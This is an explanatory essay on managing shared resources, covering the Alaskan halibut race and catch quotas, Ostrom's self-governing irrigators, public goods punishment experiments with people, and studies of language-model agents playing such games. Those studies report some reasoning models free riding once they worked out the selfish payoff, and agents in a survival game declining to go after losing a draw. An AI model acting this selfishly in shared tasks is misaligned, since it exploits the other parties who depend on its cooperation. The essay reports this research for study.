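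The agreement did not bind outsiders, and in the 1970s many new and part-time fishermen ignored it. The full-time crews who had supported it began to drop out. The commission liked the scheme, but government lawyers concluded that the commission had no authority to make the rests compulsory, and neither country had the staff or money to police them. The fishers gave up the scheme in 1977.

The race then became extreme. Halibut were plentiful again and fetched good prices, longline gear was cheap, and almost any boat could carry it. Crab boats joined in after the Bering Sea crab stocks declined. Between 1982 and 1984 most crews switched to a circular hook that doubled their fishing power. They also adopted machines that strip fish off the hooks, but the commission banned these machines in 1987. Some crews set more line than they could haul in before the closing hour. The number of active owners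 rose from 2,744 in 1985 to 4,206 in 1990, according to Hartley and Fina's *Changes in Fleet Capacity Following the Introduction of Individual Vessel Quotas*.

Some of those owners were adapting to a rule that did not exist yet. In 1983 the regional fishery council proposed a three-year ban on new entrants, but the federal government rejected it, partly because its budget office objected that the boats already in the fishery would keep racing. Fishers still expected some limit on entry, with rights given free to people who had a record of catches. Kotlarov reports that some boats fished at a loss to build up such a record. The prospect of a limit therefore brought in more of the boats it was supposed to remove. The council later decided to count only landings up to 1990, but some people kept entering, hoping it would change its mind.

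### Regulated open access

Homans and Wilen (1997), in *A Model of Regulated Open Access Resource Use*, developed a theory of this pattern. Unlike Gordon's open fishery, theirs has a regulator, who chooses a catch that keeps the stock safe and enforces it by adjusting the length of the season. Boats enter until there is no profit left, and the catch, stock, fleet size and season length reach equilibrium together.

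A simple version shows where the profit goes. Suppose the season opens with a stock $X$, the regulator wants a catch $Q$, and each of $E$ boats takes a fraction $q$ of the remaining fish per day. After $T$ days the fleet has caught $X(1-e^{-qET})$. The regulator must therefore close the season when the number of boat-days reaches

$$D = ET = \frac{1}{q}\ln\frac{X}{X-Q}.$$

The number of boats does not appear on the right-hand side. Taking this catch from this stock requires the same number of boat-days whether forty boats do the work or four thousand. Let fish sell at a price $p$, let a day at sea cost $v$, and let $f$ be the cost of fitting out a boat for the season. Boats enter until $pQ = vD + fE$, which gives

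$$E = \frac{pQ-vD}{f}, \qquad T = \frac{fD}{pQ-vD}.$$

All revenue left after running costs is spent on fitting out boats. Suppose a hypothetical catch is worth \$30 million and requires 10,000 boat-days at \$1,000 each, and fitting out a boat costs \$10,000. Then 2,000 boats enter and the season lasts five days. Forty boats could take the same catch in 250 days and leave a profit of \$19.6 million.

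Higher prices and better gear make the race worse. If the price rises by half, the fleet grows to 3,500 boats and the season falls below three days. If a better hook doubles everyone's fishing power at the original price, 2,500 boats enter and the season lasts two days. No one ends up richer in either case, and the stock doesn't suffer, since the catch is the same. The fishers harm themselves by wasting money, and feedback from the sea gives them no reason to stop, because next year's stock looks fine however many boats took part.

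The halibut record fits this well. Commercial landings rose from 22 million pounds in 1977 to 74 million in 1988, while the season became much shorter. Hartley and Fina qualify the point about waste by noting that most halibut boats also fished for other species and earned less than a quarter of their revenue from halibut, so they were not idle for the other 360 days. This probably also explains why so many boats joined the halibut season, since the extra cost of doing so was low.

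The stock survives only if the regulator chooses a safe catch and sticks to it. Berck and Costello (2000), in *Overharvesting the traditional fishery with a captured regulator*, study a regulator that permits overfishing, which is one explanation for steep declines in regulated fisheries. Regulators can also misjudge the stock. The halibut commission raised the Gulf limit to 38 million pounds in 1964, found that it had overestimated the stock, and had cut the limit to 12 million by 1974. It preferred gradual cuts to spare the fleet. Meanwhile, boats outside its control that were fishing for other species killed almost 15 million pounds of halibut a year.

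The race caused other harm too. Processors received most of the year's fish within days and froze it, so shoppers could rarely buy it fresh. "The real loser is the consuming public," an official of the commission told the Los Angeles Times (1992). Crews had only one or two days to fish, so they could not wait for better weather, and many were hurt or killed. Lines they abandoned on the seabed kept catching fish, a loss that Kotlarov puts at an average of 1.8 million pounds a year.

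### Individual quotas

The council approved individual quotas in 1991, by seven votes to four, and they took effect in 1995. Each holder owns a percentage of an area's catch limit, can fish that share at any time in a season of about eight months, and can sell it. A crew that stays in port during a storm no longer loses fish to its rivals. Officials deduct each landing from the holder's account. If a crew exceeds its quota by up to 10%, officials subtract the excess from the next year's allowance. Larger overruns can lead to confiscation.

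The race to fish stopped almost at once. Before 1995 the catch had exceeded the limit in some areas by as much as 7.6%; since then it has averaged 6% below the limit. Losses to abandoned gear fell by about 90%. Vessel losses and deaths fell significantly in the first six years, although 15 people died in the halibut and sablefish fisheries between 2001 and 2015. By 1999 only 1,613 boats were landing halibut, but that was still a large fleet for the catch. They averaged five trips each, and Hartley and Fina estimate that a full-time boat could make 25.

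Halibut came to be sold mostly fresh, and its price rose. Only part of this was a gain for society, because some of the money had previously gone to processors. Canadian fishermen, who had switched to individual quotas a few years earlier, also lost part of the high price they had earned while the Alaskans were still racing.

Individual quotas did not keep halibut abundant. Landings peaked at nearly 75 million pounds in 2002 and were below 24 million by 2014. The fish also grew more slowly, for reasons that biologists don't fully understand. The average 20-year-old female measured 168 cm in 1985 and 123 cm in 2014. KMXT's *Halibut Commission data shows smaller fish and less fish across the Pacific* (2025) reports that stocks are at historic lows. A quota holder has a secure share of the total catch, but its size still depends on ocean conditions and the Halibut Commission's judgement.

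### Evidence from other fisheries

It is harder to establish whether individual quotas protect fish elsewhere. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) compared 121 fisheries that had adopted them with the rest of a global sample of 11,135, using catches from 1950 to 2003. It defined a fishery as collapsed if its catch was below 10% of its highest previous catch. By 2003, fisheries with individual quotas were about half as likely to be collapsed as the others.

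The result could reflect selection, since countries such as Iceland and New Zealand may have given quotas to fisheries that were already in good shape. The study therefore matched quota fisheries with others from the same ecosystem, genus or species, and separately compared each fishery with its own past. In the matched comparisons, fisheries with quotas had a collapse rate about 7 percentage points lower, and the gap grew by roughly half a point for every year the quotas stayed in place. Collapse was spreading among the other fisheries at about the same pace, so the quotas roughly cancelled the trend.

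Matching can't separate the effect of individual shares from that of the catch limit that comes with them. Every fishery with individual quotas has a total limit, usually one that scientists helped to set, while many of the others had no effective limit. The halibut stock recovered under a total limit while the fleet was still racing to catch fish. The study is good evidence for combining shares with a limit, but it probably attributes some of the limit's effect to the shares. Catches are also an imperfect measure of fish stocks, as the researchers acknowledge, because a deep quota cut to rebuild a stock could be counted as a collapse.

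The effect on racing is better established. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, paired each of 39 American fisheries that adopted such quotas with a similar one that did not, and compared the two before and after the change. On average, quota fisheries took about one month longer to land 80% of their catch (Birkenbach, *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"*), so halibut was an extreme case. In a handful of the fisheries, the season became shorter. These tended to involve cheaper species that crews caught alongside more valuable ones, and crews probably hurried through the cheap fish to leave time for the others.

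Officials allocated the halibut quota according to past catches, so owners of boats under 35 feet made up 46% of the recipients but got 8% of the quota. Hired crew got none, and anyone who came later had to buy quota. Kotlarov cites research that attributes the decline of remote fishing communities partly to the programme. In *Slowing the race to fish*, Birkenbach and colleagues accept that some of the savings from catch shares reflect consolidation, which may enrich some owners without helping the wider community.

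The council had foreseen much of this. It capped the share that one person could own at 0.5% in the Gulf and southeastern Alaska, kept small holdings from merging, and required most later buyers to be on board when their quota was fished. But the original recipients could hire a skipper and stay ashore. Fishermen complained that this amounted to leasing, and that crews earned less because owners took part of the catch's value as rent. Fishermen began proposing amendments before the programme had fully started, and the council set up a yearly review to deal with them. The council had ended one harmful form of competition, but it had to keep adjusting the rules as owners found new ways to profit from them.

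### Irrigators who write their own rules

Unlike the halibut fishers, whose rules came from a commission, the groups Ostrom studied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) had made their own rules, some of which had lasted for centuries. They included farmers around Valencia in Spain, where rain is scarce, who share canals fed by the river Turia. In May 1435, 84 farmers from two of the canals met in a monastery and approved written regulations. These set out who had a right to water, how to share it in good and bad years, who would maintain the canals, how to choose officials and what fines to impose.

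Water rights here are tied to the land, and farmers take water in turn. When the water reaches a farm, the farmer may take as much as the crops need but may not waste any. A farmer who misses a turn waits for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops in most danger get water first, and officials increasingly decide how long each farmer may keep the gate open. The rules change with the condition of the river, and everyone knows beforehand how they will change.

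The farmers on each canal elect one of their own to run it, and he employs guards to patrol it. The heads of the canals, who depend on the same river as the people they judge, also form a water court. It meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral and settles disputes on the spot, without lawyers.

Much of the monitoring requires no paid inspectors. A farmer near the end of a turn would like to keep the water a little longer, and the next farmer would like to start early, but both are at the canal, so each stops the other. In the terms used earlier for detection and fines, $q$ is close to 1. Ostrom found something similar at Alanya in Turkey, where fishers had come to blows over the best places to set their nets. After about a decade of trial and error, they were drawing lots for places each September and moving along by one place a day. A fisher whose turn it is at a good spot will be there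 to notice anyone else using it.

The penalties in Ostrom's long-lasting cases were surprisingly small at first and grew with repeated or serious offences. In the theory of repeated games, by contrast, punishments are often as harsh as they can credibly be. Ostrom argues that small penalties can work because most people in these groups will keep a rule as long as they believe others are keeping it too. A small fine shows the offender that the guards are watching and everyone else that cheats get caught. Unlike a trigger strategy, it also does little damage if the offence was a mistake or a desperate act in a bad year.

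Ostrom drew eight "design principles" from the cases that had lasted:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start low and increase.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
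7. Governments let the users organise.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, the organisation has several levels.

The halibut fishers' rest agreement met some of these conditions. The fishers wrote it, met every year to revise it, and monitored each other. It failed the first principle because nobody could keep new boats out, and partly failed the seventh because the governments found no legal way to back it. This is only one case, but it suggests that monitoring by users does little good when people who never agreed to the rules can start using the resource.

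### How well the principles hold up

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás analysed 91 studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), the main review of the later evidence, and found the principles well supported. They recommended splitting three of them, for example by separating monitoring of the users from monitoring of the resource. This distinction is useful in any fishery where officials count the landings accurately but misjudge the stock.

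Survivorship bias is a serious worry, because researchers who study mainly the groups that lasted can't tell whether failed groups had the same rules. Ostrom did look at failures, including other Turkish fisheries, and found that they met fewer of the principles. But researchers who already know how a case turned out may see good rules in the successes and bad ones in the failures. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a group with plenty of water or fish can more easily pay for guards and keep fines small. Copeland and Taylor's *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons* presents a model in which some economies protect a resource only when its price is high enough, and otherwise leave it open to all. Good rules would then partly reflect the resource's value.

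A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management across Contexts* (Slough et al., 2021) reports coordinated trials in six countries, which introduced community monitoring in 400 randomly chosen communities and compared them with 347 others. Most of the 400 took up regular monitoring within the year. Use of the shared resources fell, and users became more satisfied and better informed, but all the effects were modest. Outsiders introduced the monitoring, so it lacked the history behind Valencia's water court, and a year is too short to show whether a community will keep it up. Still, this is the best evidence so far that monitoring itself reduces overuse, and isn't just something successful communities happen to have.

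## Experiments on punishing free riders, with people and with language models

Monitoring shows who broke a rule, but someone still has to act on it, and doing so usually uses up time, money or goodwill. In a village or a fishing port, it is hard to tell why people punish rule-breakers. They may be angry, expect to gain from better behaviour later, or simply be doing their job. Economists therefore study punishment in the laboratory, where they can add or remove the chance to punish and keep everything else the same. Researchers now run the same games with language models.

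### Who pays for punishment

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used a public goods game in which four people each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a group project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every member, including those who gave nothing. A contributed token is therefore worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it. Each member earns 32 tokens if all four give everything and 20 if nobody gives anything. If three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the fourth earns 44 and the others earn 24.

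One version of the game adds a second stage, in which everyone sees what the others gave and can assign deduction points to them. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. The free rider gained 12 tokens by giving nothing (44 instead of 32), so four points cancel the gain.

Suppose one member pays for all four points, and the free rider gives in full from the next round on. The punisher's earnings rise from 24 to 32 per round, which more than covers the 4 tokens spent. But the other two contributors also earn 8 more per round without having paid for the punishment. Punishing a free rider is therefore itself a public good, and someone who contributes to the project but leaves the punishing to others is a *second-order free rider*. If the groups break up after every round, a selfish player has no reason to punish, since only strangers will benefit from the free rider's reform.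 Free riders who expect everyone to be selfish will then expect no punishment.

Trigger strategies in repeated games avoid this problem, because players who punish by stopping their contributions save money. However, this hurts every other member of the group, including those who contributed, whereas deduction points hurt only their target.

Each deduction point costs the group as a whole 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, while a contributed token adds only 0.6 to the group's total. A point must therefore raise later contributions by about seven tokens in total ($4/0.6 \approx 6.7$) for the group to break even. If it makes the target give one more token in every later round, that takes seven rounds. Whether punishment raises the group's earnings depends on how long the group stays together.

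### People punish strangers

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2000), Fehr and Gächter tested whether people punish when they can't gain by it. Their 112 participants played with the numbers above, but each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for the round, and punishing one person cost from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. If each of the other three players spent one token to punish a lone free rider who had earned 44, the free rider's earnings would fall to 30.8, less than contributing would have earned.

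Some participants stayed in the same group of four for ten rounds, and others joined a new random group each round. All played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and knew when each set would end. Even in the fixed groups, the screen listed the others' contributions in a random order, so nobody could build a reputation. If everyone were selfish and knew that the others were too, nobody would punish or contribute in any of these conditions, by the same backward reasoning that predicts constant defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

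Without punishment, this prediction was nearly right by the last round, when between 53% and 75% of participants gave nothing and the rest gave little. With punishment, average contributions stayed between 50% and 95% of the endowment. In the fixed groups, 82.5% of participants gave everything in the last round, even though there were no later rounds in which they could benefit from continued cooperation. The less a free rider had given compared with the others, the more heavily participants punished that person and the more anger contributors reported. Fehr and Gächter suggest that this anger makes the threat of punishment believable.

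Fehr and Gächter repeated the test in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), with groups arranged so that no two people met twice, and people again paid to punish. According to Reason's *Spare the Rod, Spoil Society*, they saw this willingness to punish as one key to cooperation among unrelated strangers. But participants may not have fully grasped that they would never meet again, and may have punished out of a habit that is useful in ordinary life. *Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation* bears on this possibility because its participants learned about the punishments only later, so punishing couldn't change anyone's behaviour during the game. If people punished mainly to improve later behaviour, they should have punished less in this setting, but they punished slightly more.

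People who punish strangers can still be locally rational, because they may care about fairness or getting even. Their behavior contradicts the assumption that they care only about tokens.

Without punishment, even slight selfishness can also make contributions collapse. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline to people who will contribute if others do, but want to give somewhat less than the others. Suppose each member of a group gives 12 tokens in the first round, and in every later round gives 80% of the others' average from the round before. By the tenth round each member gives 1.6 tokens, although nobody planned to give nothing.

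### Ten rounds or fifty

Higher contributions don't guarantee higher earnings, because punishment destroys tokens. Engelmann and Nikiforakis note that groups who could punish often earned less than groups who could not. Yong (2008), in *Winners don't punish*, describes a study by Anna Dreber, Martin Nowak and colleagues in which the players who earned most punished least. If punishers do worse than other people and their groups do no better, it is hard to see how a taste for punishment could have evolved.

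Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton suspected that the experiments had been too short. In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), they kept the groups fixed and compared games of 10 and 50 rounds, with and without punishment. Punishment clearly raised earnings only in the longer game. Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* reports that players in that game earned a lot more with punishment than without it, because they contributed more and needed to punish less. As Gächter put it, "punishment just works as a threat." This fits the arithmetic above, in which the cost of punishing comes early and the extra contributions continue for as long as the group stays together.

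The threat of punishment weakened in the final round. National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* describes players in that round risking free riding or punishing others with impunity. Gächter argues that the last round isn't much like real life, where people seldom know exactly when a relationship will end.

The benefits may be smaller outside the laboratory, for at least two reasons. Engelmann and Nikiforakis object that the experiment limited the punishment strategies people could use. In a real group, people who know who punished them can retaliate, and a feud can last as long as the cooperation does. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) point out that in a typical experiment people start every round with the same resources, however harshly they punished each other in the last one. In their example, hunters beat a lazy companion, which tires everyone involved, so they catch less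 the next day and become weaker still. Since people punish most heavily in the early rounds, the damage could grow over time and cancel the benefit of a longer horizon. But if people give up punishment altogether, cooperation may break down anyway.

### Punishing the people who contribute

The rules let players punish anyone in their group, not only free riders. Herrmann and colleagues ran the game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without in 16 cities, including Boston, Melbourne, Minsk, Riyadh and Muscat. Their 1,120 participants were all undergraduates with similar backgrounds. In every city, some people paid to punish members who had given at least as much as they had, which the researchers call *antisocial punishment*. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, but in some other cities people punished generous members as harshly as free riders.

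The cities differed mainly in antisocial punishment, and much less in how participants treated free riders. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions. With punishment available, cities' average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of the endowment. Without it, they ranged from about 25% to about 58%. In some cities, the chance to punish didn't raise contributions at all.

Revenge explains part of this. Nobody knew who had punished them, but a free rider could guess it was a contributor, and people punished in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. Low contributors gave significantly more after being punished in only 11 of the 16 cities, and the increase tended to be smaller where antisocial punishment was more common (a rank correlation of −0.87). This makes sense, since people who expect punishment whether or not they contribute have little reason to contribute.

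Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation, such as disapproval of tax evasion, were weak. The study covered only 16 cities, with one group of students in each, so it can't establish causation. But its results count against the idea that letting people punish one another is enough to sustain cooperation. Most earlier experiments took place in the kinds of cities where antisocial punishment is rare.

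Theory also gives a reason for caution. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, modelled people who punish those who break a rule, those who fail to punish rule-breakers, and so on. This solves the second-order problem because leaving the punishment to others is also punished, but it makes almost any rule stable once the rule is common.

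For example, suppose a custom requires each of four people to throw away 10 of their 20 tokens every round. If anyone refuses, the other three each assign that person two deduction points, and they do the same to anyone who fails to punish a refuser. A refuser saves 10 tokens but loses 18, and someone who fails to punish saves 2 but loses at least 12. So everyone obeys, nobody needs to punish, and the group loses 40 tokens every round. The custom survives, whether or not it benefits the group, because the penalty is larger than the cost of obeying. Like the folk theorem, the result shows which behavior can last, but not whether that behavior is beneficial.

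### Language models choose how to sanction

In the first of the experiments with language models, seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, each agent chose between a group whose members could sanction each other and one whose members could not. For *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues adapted this design from an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran with people in 2006.

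Each agent had 20 tokens to contribute or keep. Contributions to a group's project grew by 60%, and the members shared the result equally. Members of the sanctioning group got another 20 tokens to keep or spend on sanctions. One token spent on a reward gave the target 1 token, and one token spent on punishment took away 3. Each agent in this group earned 52 tokens per round if all contributed fully and 40 if none did. The agents could see anonymous records of the previous five rounds. The prompts didn't suggest a goal.

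The table compares some of the models with people. "Free riding" means contributing 5 tokens or fewer, and the last column gives the number of punishments per reward.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Free riding | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | Near zero at the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
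| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The models at the bottom of the table are *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before they answer. They contributed less than the ordinary models. Explanations from o1-mini often included the point that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff when nobody could sanction it. The researchers conclude that better reasoning doesn't by itself lead to cooperation and may undermine it.

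That conclusion slightly overstates the results. With more reasoning, o3-mini contributed more, although earnings fell. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its high setting come from a single run each, and reasoning models differ from the others in more than how much they reason. The safer conclusion is that several models from 2024 and early 2025 worked out the selfish solution and acted on it.

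The models also relied on rewards where people relied on punishment. A reward moves a token from one member to another, so the group loses nothing, while each punishment destroys 4 tokens. GPT-4o's groups contributed less than Llama's but earned slightly more (48.1 tokens per round against 46.8), presumably because GPT-4o's groups never punished. But members have to keep giving rewards for good behaviour to continue, whereas a threat of punishment that works uses no tokens. In the long run, a group that relies on rewards also has no inexpensive way to deal with a member who ignores them.

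### Contracts, mediators and changing partners

In the tests by Tewolde and colleagues, both reasoning and non-reasoning models defected in single-round games. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers had told every agent to maximise its own points, so defection was the correct choice.

They then added the four arrangements that make cooperation rational: repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts. In repeated play, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. When partners changed every round, agents could see each new partner's record.

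A *mediator* is a program that players can let decide for them, and whose plan they all know beforehand. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate if both players hand over their decision, and to defect on behalf of a player who hands over alone. If the other player hands over, you get 2 by handing over too and at most 1 by acting for yourself. If the other player doesn't, the mediator defects for you, which is the best you could have done yourself. Handing over is therefore never the worse choice, and nobody can exploit it.

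A *contract* changes the payoffs through payments between the players. In the same prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0, suppose both sign a contract that requires a lone defector to pay the other player 1.5. Each then ends up with 1.5. Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other player does, because defecting against a cooperator brings less than the 2 from cooperating, and cooperating against a defector brings more than the 1 from defecting too.

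The models had to design these arrangements themselves. Each model proposed a mediator or a contract, all of them voted on the proposals, and they then played under the winning one. The table shows where the group ended up under each arrangement, on a scale from universal defection (0) to universal cooperation (1).

| Arrangement | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | All four games, after selection |
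|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play, same partners | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, each partner's record | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | not measured |
| Changing partners, longer chain of records | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | not measured |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Changing partners roughly halved the benefit of repeated play. Part of the problem is again second-order free riding. An agent that refuses to cooperate with a known cheat helps the group, but its record now shows a defection, and the next partner may mistake it for a cheat. In theory, a longer chain of records solves this by showing whom the agent was playing against and how that player had behaved before. The models did no better with the longer chain and probably somewhat worse, though results varied a lot between games.

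They also made poor use of the short records, cooperating less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record yet. They cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In repeated play with the same partner, the probability of another round made no difference. This is less puzzling, because the researchers tested probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma, all above the threshold of one half at which trigger strategies start to work.

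The gap between contracts and the alternatives was much wider in the public goods game, which had three players. In repeated play, an agent can punish a free rider only by holding back its own contribution, which also hurts the third player. A contract penalizes only the free rider, with a penalty set in advance. In 94% of cases, the contracts that the models proposed for this game made contributing the best choice whatever the others did.

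The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. With no arrangement in place, this competition eliminated the little cooperation there was, but with repeated play, mediators or contracts, it led to almost full cooperation, because the models that failed to cooperate earned less and lost their users. The simulation used only payoffs the six models had already earned against each other, so it can't show what would happen if somebody built an agent to exploit the others.

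Contracts and mediators need an outsider who can collect the payments or carry out the plan. The experiment provides this outsider without charging the agents, so it doesn't resolve who would pay for enforcement elsewhere. Two AI agents that trade on the same platform may well have such an outsider, whereas two countries that share a fishery do not.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, propose that platforms take on this role earlier, when people choose which agents to deploy. In one of their examples, two parties bargain over a contract through AI agents. Each can use a strong or a cheap model, and the second party can also add a tool that shows market prices and strengthens its position. Both choose cheap models, the second party adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. With strong models and no tool, they would have earned 3.91 and 4.23. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose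 cheap models, but their joint earnings rise from 7.80 to 8.47.

Those who lose from such measures may also resist them. Under the ban, the first party's earnings rise to 4.62, while the second party's fall slightly, to 3.85. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that a ban can stifle useful tools or lead people to evade it. Payments are more flexible, and the two describe cases in which the promise of a payment is enough to change behaviour, so the platform never has to pay. But a platform can make such promises only if it already controls prices or access, and in many open networks of agents no one has that control.

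### Rules that agents write and rules that a search finds

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) tested whether language-model agents would write their own fines, as the irrigators of Valencia did. Six GPT-OSS-120B agents played a public goods game for 40 rounds. In each round they had 10 tokens, the pool grew by half, and they could spend a token to take 3 from another player. Every ten rounds an overseer removed the poorest player.

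In some runs, the agents proposed and voted on rules every ten rounds. In others, they had to follow rules that a separate program had developed beforehand, using a language model to generate and revise them over 30 iterations. The researchers scored each run on a combination of productivity, survival and harm, with a maximum of about 0.6. The program's rules scored 0.472, and the agents' own rules scored 0.376.

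The search had found that everyone should contribute all 10 tokens and spend 1 token on punishing anyone who didn't. In 30 runs across three games, the agents never proposed punishing each other this way. They set minimum contributions and called for fairness. One of their rules included a 5% penalty for low contributions, but they didn't assign anyone to impose it.

Their reluctance is odd, because the overseer had made punishment profitable. A player who spends 1 token to take 3 from a rival gains 2 tokens on that rival, which helps the player avoid elimination. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that self-governing groups are reluctant to legislate against their own members, but the farmers of Valencia weren't, and neither were the many people who joined the sanctioning group in the 2006 experiment. Since the test used only one model, a likelier explanation may be that developers train models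 to be agreeable. The preference for rewards in the earlier experiment fits this explanation.

The researchers then changed the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter instead of growing. Even if everyone contributed 10 tokens, each agent now got back only 7.5, so the sensible rule was to contribute nothing. Agents who wrote their own rules could see the change, adapted to it and scored 0.536, while agents with no rules scored 0.513. Those with the rules from the search kept contributing everything and punishing anyone who refused, and they scored lowest, at 0.477. As Boyd and Richerson had warned, punishment sustained a wasteful custom just as well as it had sustained a useful one.

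Niranjani and colleagues recommend starting with rules found by a search and letting the agents amend them. That seems sensible, provided the agents don't abolish the punishment.

### A model trained on group rewards

The developers of all the models so far had trained them mainly to do well individually. Training a model on the success of a whole team might seem a more direct way to get cooperation. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model this way. Copies of the model worked in organisations of up to nine agents on tasks such as writing software, and every copy received the same reward, based on the group's result. The researchers saved versions of the model during training and tested them on games it had not been trained on.

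In a public goods game without punishment, contributions rose from 49% of the endowment at step 50 of training to 81% at step 100, then fell to 31% at step 150. By the end of training, at step 200, they had recovered to about half, no better than at step 50. All versions of the model began the game generously, but the later ones contributed less as the game went on. From step 150 on, nobody contributed anything in the final round in 71% of runs, compared with 23% at step 100. When the researchers added a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training. Punishment affected contributions far more than anything the model had learned from its group rewards.

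The other games show a similar pattern. In the *stag hunt*, eight agents each choose between hunting a stag, which pays best but needs at least six hunters, and hunting a hare, which pays 4 tokens for certain. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent has no reason to defect if it can trust the others to cooperate. Even so, the share of agents that chose the stag fell from 98% to 56% during training.

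Their written reasoning became more cautious rather than more selfish, with more and more agents pointing to the safety of the hare. Each agent's caution is a reasonable response to everyone else's. If the others choose the stag 56% of the time, independently of one another, an agent who joins the hunt will find at least five of the other seven there only about a third of the time. Individually rational agents can therefore do badly together even when none of them wants to take advantage of the others.

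Group training reduced hostility. When agents could spend tokens to harm a rival team, they spent 56% of their tokens on it early in training and 10–12% near the end. But they kept most of the tokens they saved or gave them to their own team. They never put more than 1% of their tokens into a fund that would have benefited both teams.

One test put eight agents on a vessel with too little air, so that two had to leave and die for the other six to survive. The crews usually managed this, and later versions had fewer unnecessary deaths. At step 200, however, the system failed in 2 of 30 runs. The crew drew lots, but the result was not binding. Most of those chosen declined to go, and nobody replaced them before the air ran out.

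Zarov and colleagues conclude that the model's cooperation became more conditional. It persisted where somebody enforced it or where it was advantageous within the game, and declined where it depended on trust. They didn't train a comparable model on individual rewards, so it isn't clear that the group rewards caused the change. Still, the results suggest that learning to work well in a team doesn't automatically make a model more cooperative in general.

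### How far models resemble people

Avalon-M1 behaved most like the people in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. It contributed generously at first, gave less as the game went on, often gave nothing at the end, and contributed almost everything once punishment was possible. Llama's contributions and its choice of a sanctioning group matched people's, but the way it sanctioned did not. In one-shot games, recent models behave like the selfish players in textbooks, whom experimenters have rarely found among real people.

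Much of that last difference comes from the instructions. Tewolde and colleagues told their agents to care only about points, while people in laboratory experiments are paid for their points but can also care about fairness or revenge. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no stated goal, and some cooperated very well. A model's contributions therefore can't be treated as a fixed trait, as those of students in Boston or Muscat might be.

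Seven agents running on one model are also more alike than any seven people, so they can all be generous or all be selfish, which almost never happens in a human group. In Tewolde and colleagues' mixed groups, repeated play achieved only a third of the possible gains in the public goods game.

Models' training data also includes writing about these games. Tewolde and colleagues removed the names of the games and the actions from their prompts, but still suspect that the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is so common in the training data. A person who punishes a stranger in the laboratory is probably acting on anger, while a model that does the same may be reproducing text about people in that situation. The model could behave quite differently in a dilemma that nobody has written about.

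## Models in which resources and punishments respond to behaviour

In most of the experiments above, the payoffs and penalties stayed the same however the players behaved. Outside the laboratory, resources run down as people overuse them, and authorities tend to tighten enforcement when violations spread. In models that include these responses, a population can cycle between cooperation and collapse instead of settling into one of them.

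Most of them use *replicator dynamics*, a rule under which strategies that earn more spread. Among people or firms, this happens through imitation: agents now and then compare their earnings with someone else's and copy whoever is doing better. Let $x$ be the share of a large population that cooperates, and let $\pi_C$ and $\pi_D$ be the average earnings of cooperators and defectors. With a dot for the rate of change over time,

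$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(\pi_C - \pi_D).$$

The factor $x(1-x)$ makes change slow when either group is small, because few people then meet anyone worth copying. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, played against random partners, cooperators earn $2x$ and defectors earn $1+2x$. Defectors always earn 1 more, so cooperation falls from 90% to 10% in about 4.4 units of time and then approaches zero.

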